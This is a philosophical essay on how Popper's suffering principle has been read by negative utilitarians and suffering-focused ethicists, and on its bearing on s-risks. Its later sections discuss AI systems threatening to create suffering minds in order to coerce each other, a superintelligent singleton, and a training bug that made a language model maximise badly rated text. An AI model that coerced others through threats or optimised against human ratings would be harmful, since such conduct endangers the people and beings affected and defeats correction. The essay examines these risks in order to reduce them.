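In one of them, a thousand Buddhist monks are meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes. Nobody can save them, but pressing a button would release a harmless gas that fills them with euphoria. Gloor expects readers to think that pressing it would be nice but not morally urgent. The monks are like Popper's man who is doing well anyway, but the story contains no worse-off person whose needs might explain the reaction, so it avoids Ord's objection to Popper's example. The ten-minute limit may still influence people's answers, since a lifetime of extra joy would seem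 more worth providing.

Gloor's other thought experiment compares two trades. In the first, a bather walks across hot sand to reach a swim, which seems sensible. In the second, someone can use a tenth of a supercomputer's capacity to create moments of hot-sand pain and the rest to create happy moments of swimming, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. It is much less clear that the pleasure makes the pain worthwhile in the second case. Gloor concludes that the trades people accept in their own lives may not be a guide to what we should impose on others. This supports Popper's claim that one person's pain cannot be outweighed by another's pleasure, and suggests why the same claim is harder to believe when the pain and pleasure belong to one person.

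The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* of 2015 defends the theory but does not count Popper as a proponent, because he intended his principle only "as a heuristic for policy-making". On this point it agrees with Ord, whose other arguments it rejects. The FAQ also makes an argument that would support Popper's objection to a single pain-pleasure scale. If happiness and suffering lay on one scale, as temperatures do, we could put the zero point anywhere, and we cannot. This argument is unconvincing, because a bank balance also has a natural zero and is still a single scale on which deposits cancel overdrafts.

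The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld's *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999) is closer to Popper's position than the FAQ is. According to Knutsson and Vinding's notes, Mayerfeld defends a duty to relieve suffering that other moral considerations may override, and he grounds human rights partly in an interest in autonomy. He also holds that lifelong bliss for any number of people could not justify allowing one person's lifelong torture. Popper also combined a principle about suffering with others that protect people's freedom, but Mayerfeld develops the combination at book length. Mayerfeld also argues that the duty does not discriminate between species, whereas Popper's note refers to "human suffering".

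Van den Berg's *Victims as the Central Focus of Ethics* (2018) also includes animals, and uses the chapter 9 note as an epigraph. The epigraph omits "I believe" and "In my opinion", so Popper's opinion reads like an established result.

Knutsson and Vinding mention Popper only in two notes to their introduction. In one, they place him among writers who give great weight to consequences without being pure consequentialists. In the other, they write that he "seemed" to give suffering a particularly high priority in politics, while also holding "a firm and general moral asymmetry". This reading is more cautious than Vinding's reply to Ord, and it fits Popper's endnotes and chapter 24 better than either side's account in that dispute.

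| Work | Passage used | What the work takes from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* | Chapter 9 note, with a reference to the chapter 5 note | The main source of negative utilitarianism | Limits of rational argument; equal sharing |
| *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* | No particular passage | A guide for policy similar to negative utilitarianism | Tolerance and tyranny; equal sharing |
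| Knutsson and Vinding | Both notes, chapter 24 and the Brussels address | A general asymmetry, with special priority in politics | Tolerance and tyranny; equal sharing |
| Van den Berg, epigraph | Chapter 9 note | Priority for victims | Signs that this is an opinion; equal sharing |
| Socrethics | Chapter 9 note | No compensation between different people | The wider claim about pain and pleasure |

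Selective quotation can change how readers understand Popper. In his earlier reply to Ord, Knutsson cites the philosopher James Griffin, who wrote in 1979 that Popper "answered for the majority". The accompanying quotation omits Popper's statement that pain cannot be outweighed, which comes between the appeal for help and the passage on the least amount of avoidable suffering. A majority may well accept the rest, but far fewer people would accept the omitted statement. The shortened version fits the doctrine Griffin described, on which promoting happiness is a real but lesser obligation.

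Recent writers have relied on that sentence. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Suffering-focused ethics* accurately describes Popper as a critic of utilitarianism who held that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, and whose criticism "aligns with" suffering-focused ethics.

Later readers have most neglected Popper's demand that people share unavoidable suffering as equally as possible. Ord and Knutsson both quote his call for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" but omit this demand, which is the second half of the same sentence. The quotation site Quotewise prints the whole sentence. Without the second half, readers can't tell that Popper cared about who bears suffering as well as how much there is.

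## How far Popper's principle supports concern with s-risks

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor credit Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term. They define s-risks by comparing the suffering an event would cause with all the future suffering that people should expect and might be able to influence. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, instead use past suffering as the benchmark, requiring suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

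Both definitions cover futures that also contain a great deal of happiness. The Center's example is a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. About one being in ten billion would be unhappy, but the unhappy would outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by roughly a hundred trillion to one.

### How AI could cause or prevent an s-risk

Numbers like these depend on civilization spreading through space, and usually on many of its inhabitants being conscious computer programs, or "digital minds". Philosophers disagree about whether a program could suffer. S-risk researchers care about advanced AI because it could make such a civilization possible and keep its values fixed for a very long time. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) describes several ways this could go wrong.

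S-risks could arise, for example, from conflict between powerful AI systems. Suppose two systems compete for the same resources, and one threatens to create a large number of suffering minds unless the other gives way. Neither has suffering as an end in itself, and both would prefer a deal. But rational parties can still fail to reach one, as states do when they go to war, for example because one side wrongly thinks the other is bluffing.

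Malevolent people could also use AI. Psychologists have found that sadism tends to occur with manipulativeness and psychopathy, so people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually good at gaining power. A sadistic dictator who secured stable rule could cause suffering indefinitely.

Other s-risks don't require cruelty or conflict. A civilization might make digital minds do its computational work, or run simulations of evolution so detailed that the simulated animals feel pain. The suffering would be a by-product, as it is in factory farming, and might continue simply because preventing it would take resources.

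AI might also prevent s-risks. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could stop almost any such outcome if it had good values and became a "singleton", the single highest decision-maker in the world. Popper would probably have distrusted this remedy, because a singleton with good values would be a benevolent dictator, which his third principle was meant to guard against. Sotala and Gloor also warn that a small mistake in a recipe for utopia could cause more suffering than a superintelligence with completely alien goals would.

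### Popper's absence from the main texts

The Center on Long-Term Risk's introductory series has three parts: its case for suffering-focused ethics, the 2016 essay on s-risks, and DiGiovanni's guide. None of them mentions Popper, and neither do Sotala and Gloor. The case for suffering-focused ethics draws on the philosophers Jan Narveson, Christoph Fehige, David Benatar and Peter Singer, along with Epicurus and Buddhism. Sotala and Gloor come closest when they cite Toby Ord's essay against negative utilitarianism, which quotes Popper, but they cite it for the view that no happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain severity.

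Knutsson and Vinding mention both Popper and s-risks in their introduction to suffering-focused ethics, but separately. They discuss s-risks under practical priorities, where the argument depends on two conditions. The moral view must be sensitive to the scale of suffering, and s-risks must be the largest source of suffering in expectation, which means multiplying each possible amount by its probability. Popper's formula about the least amount of avoidable suffering seems to meet the first condition. The second is a factual claim about the future that nothing in his notes supports.

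If Popper influenced the main s-risk texts at all, he therefore probably did so indirectly, through the debate about negative utilitarianism and then through suffering-focused ethics. The 2016 essay relies on suffering-focused ethics for part of its moral case. The clearest personal link is Magnus Vinding, who defended Popper's asymmetry against Ord and several of whose works DiGiovanni cites. But the asymmetry has older sources, and people could have started to worry about s-risks even if Popper had never written about suffering.

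### Concern without the asymmetry

People can also be concerned about s-risks without thinking that suffering matters more than happiness. A classical utilitarian thinks a future with 10²⁰ miserable lives is as bad as a future with 10²⁰ happy lives is good, and so has a very strong reason to prevent the miserable one. Sotala and Gloor add that someone who believes in rights could object to an s-risk because it would trap minds in suffering. A prioritarian, who thinks that helping people matters more the worse off they are, would put the victims first.

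There are also practical reasons for concern with s-risks. Few people work on them, so there may still be easy ways to reduce them. DiGiovanni also suggests that people who are unsure which moral theory is true should favour actions that most theories support. Moral theories disagree about what makes a future good, but nearly all agree that severe suffering is bad.

The asymmetry matters when people have to give something up to reduce an s-risk. According to Sotala and Gloor, a classical utilitarian might accept a period in which most lives are miserable if enough happy lives followed. Popper rejects this trade in his Brussels address, where he says the argument is no better if the promised happiness is great or if many later generations would enjoy it. His chapter 9 note also implies that, in the Center's example, the 10³⁵ happy beings do not make up for the 10²⁵ unhappy ones. His rejection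 of such trades is the strongest support for concern with s-risks in his writing.

### Certain relief or a small chance of preventing catastrophe

Popper's writings fit less well with the way many people argue for prioritizing s-risks. Suppose a charity can fund one of two projects. The first will certainly relieve 10 units of suffering this year. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would involve a billion units. Multiplying the chance by the size gives an expected reduction of 1,000 units, 100 times that of the first. Anyone who minimizes expected suffering must choose the second project, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

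DiGiovanni acknowledges that some decision theorists think it irrational to let tiny probabilities of enormous harms override much more likely harms, but replies that s-risks may not be that improbable. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that many scenarios could lead to astronomical suffering, so the chance of at least one occurring may be fairly high even if each is unlikely. For example, if twenty independent scenarios each have a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one occurring is about 18 per cent.

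However, the scenarios are not independent. Many of them require both digital minds that can suffer and a civilization that spreads through space, so if either assumption is false, none of those scenarios can happen. A high probability of an s-risk also doesn't make any particular project likely to prevent one. For example, the risk could be one in ten while a charity's chance of averting it is one in a million.

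Popper discusses remote benefits in note 6 to chapter 9, which considers whether a good end can justify bad means. He first asks how far people can rely on the means to produce the end. The immediate result of an action is usually more certain than a distant one, so anyone who accepts an evil now for a benefit later relies on a causal theory that may be false. Popper says that being sceptical of such theories and modest about one's own knowledge is one of the most important moral duties.

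A defender of the second project can reply that the calculation already allows for doubt, since it counts only 1,000 of the billion units as the project's expected benefit. But that result depends on the estimate of one in a million. If the true chance were one in a hundred million, the expected benefit would be 10 units and the two projects would be equally good. Nobody has records that could show which of these chances is right. The second project might also backfire. If it had a 0.99-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe, the expected reduction would also fall to 10 units.

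Popper's scepticism doesn't settle the choice, though. He says it applies especially when the immediate result is itself an evil, as when revolutionaries start a civil war to bring about a better society. The second project harms nobody directly, and its drawback is that it leaves 10 units of suffering unrelieved.

### Sacrificing one generation for another

In the same note, Popper considers Marxists who think a violent revolution would involve far less suffering than letting capitalism continue. He doubts that they can measure either amount, and asks whether other means would achieve more with less suffering. He then supposes they are right that several generations of capitalism would involve more suffering than a civil war, and asks whether we can still "condemn one generation to suffer for the sake of later generations". He leaves the question unanswered, but someone who wanted only to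 minimize total suffering would have no reason to ask it.

Popper is firmer in the Brussels address, where he says that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". The sentence goes on to mention an ideal of happiness that may never come about, which shows that he is criticizing Utopians who make people suffer now so that others can be happy later. It does not clearly forbid accepting some suffering now to prevent much more later.

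Another passage in the address bears more directly on the choice between the two projects. Popper tells his listeners not to let dreams of a beautiful world lure them away from "the claims of men who suffer here and now". People can neglect such claims without causing any suffering themselves. A government that closed a hospital to pay for s-risk research would be neglecting the patients' claims, even if it had good reasons. Someone who gave up a holiday to pay for the same research would be in a different position. In note 6, Popper recognizes a great difference between sacrificing oneself and sacrificing others.

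Popper also points out that if a principle tells us to sacrifice the present for the future, it would apply again in every later period, because each is followed by another. The calculation about the two projects has the same problem. If the future always holds far more possible suffering than the present, the people suffering at the time could lose out in every century.

S-risk researchers can answer that the present is unusual. DiGiovanni suggests that the first AI able to defeat its competitors and protect its own goals from change could put the world into a state that lasts a very long time. Popper grants every generation the same claim to consideration, but thinks that we owe our "immediate duties" to people now alive and to the generation after them. This advice is sensible if later generations can deal with the evils of their own time, but much less convincing if people now are about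 to make a mistake that nobody can undo.

It is difficult to know that this is such a moment. *The Open Society* is largely an attack on "historicism", Popper's name for the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to prophesy its course. S-risk researchers warn that a catastrophe may happen unless people act. They do not claim to know laws of history, and their warning is compatible with Popper's view that "the future depends on ourselves". But they need to make long-range judgements about technology and power, and Popper would have wanted to know how anyone could test those judgements.

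### Distant evils and negative aims

Popper wrote about human beings, and mostly about evils that the sufferers can describe. Nobody can yet hear from the possible victims of an s-risk, and many of them would not be human.

But he did not think people should ignore disasters that have never happened. Early in the Brussels address, he tells his listeners to face the possibility that the new weapons of the Second World War will destroy civilization, perhaps within a decade. Its victims could not describe that disaster either, although the bombing of Hiroshima two years earlier had shown what a single weapon could do. S-risks have no such direct precedent. The closest DiGiovanni offers is factory farming. The number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion around 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. This shows that new production methods can multiply suffering without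 anyone intending it, but gives little evidence about whether digital minds will exist or suffer.

Preventing an s-risk is also the kind of negative aim that Popper recommended, because people can pursue it without agreeing on an ideal society. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares creating a vast, happy future without vast suffering to hitting a bull's-eye, and argues that steering away from the worst futures may be easier. Sotala and Gloor apply the same idea to AI, suggesting a simple fallback goal that would take over if an AI's more ambitious goal failed certain safety checks. Nothing suggests that these writers took the idea from Popper.

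However, "reduce suffering" might be a poor fallback goal. Sotala and Gloor point out that other powerful AI systems could then coerce an AI with this goal by creating suffering or threatening to. Popper had no reason to consider this problem when he wrote about governments, but it makes a single-minded concern with suffering look more dangerous in a powerful agent.

DiGiovanni's aims are more modest than David Pearce's plan to abolish suffering. DiGiovanni thinks moving the worst futures closer to typical ones could prevent many times more suffering than removing all suffering from typical ones. Popper gives comparable advice about war in note 7 to chapter 9. He writes that people who declare they will make war impossible may undertake too much, and then have no force ready when their hopes fail. He thought the League of Nations had failed to act over Manchuria largely because people felt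 it existed to end all wars and not to wage them.

Note 6 supports s-risk work in another way. Popper allows people to use bad means to avoid worse results, and he wants them to compare the total results of different actions "as far as they can be foreseen". He sets no time limit after which results stop mattering. The practical limit is how much people can foresee, and the s-risk argument is weakest on this point.

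Popper accepted bold piecemeal engineering by reformers with enough experience, so the size of the problem is not in itself an objection. Some proposals meet this condition better than others. Researchers can test whether AI systems reach agreements in simple bargaining problems, and AI companies can strengthen their security and internal checks on power. Both can watch the results and correct their mistakes. Nobody has comparable experience of shaping a civilization spread across many galaxies.

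### Uncertainty and cooperation with other values

S-risk researchers know they may be wrong about remote effects. DiGiovanni discusses "cluelessness", the problem that the distant results of an action may depend on factors nobody can predict, and offers two responses. People can concentrate on events in the near future that would have lasting effects, or they can help later generations, who will know more, to prevent s-risks themselves. The second response is closer to Popper, because it leaves decisions to people who can see the problem. But DiGiovanni admits that it still requires knowing which changes would help those people and which would hinder them.

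The literature shows how hard this can be. In 2017, Sotala and Gloor recommended general work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue goals that people want, because it seemed likely to reduce s-risks. In 2023, DiGiovanni thought such work was unlikely to reduce them reliably. Well-aligned AI could give malevolent people more power. Nearly successful alignment could also be worse than complete failure, because an AI that cares about suffering might, through some error, try to increase it.

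Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, and a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. The mistake did little harm, and the researchers could correct it. Popper wanted reformers to work this way, making small mistakes that they could correct, but they might get no second attempt if an s-risk came about. DiGiovanni's caution about alignment work is therefore reasonable, but it also makes an estimate such as one in a million harder to trust.

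S-risk writers again come fairly close to Popper on cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk says people who want to reduce s-risks should compromise with those who want humanity to survive and spread through space, rather than fight their efforts. DiGiovanni gives the example of one group lobbying governments against space exploration while another lobbies for it. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted resources they could have used for an agreement. DiGiovanni also worries that people who combine a focus on suffering with pure consequentialism, the view that only results matter, may act rashly on a flawed picture of the world.

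These are good reasons to cooperate, but most of them concern results. R. N. Smart argued that Popper's principles of tolerance and resistance to tyranny also mattered only for their effects. A group that accepted this might stop compromising once it was strong enough to get its way alone. The Center gives a further reason, that other moral views "often also have their legitimacy". This reason is closer to Popper's principle of tolerance, and it would still apply to a group that no longer needed anyone's help.
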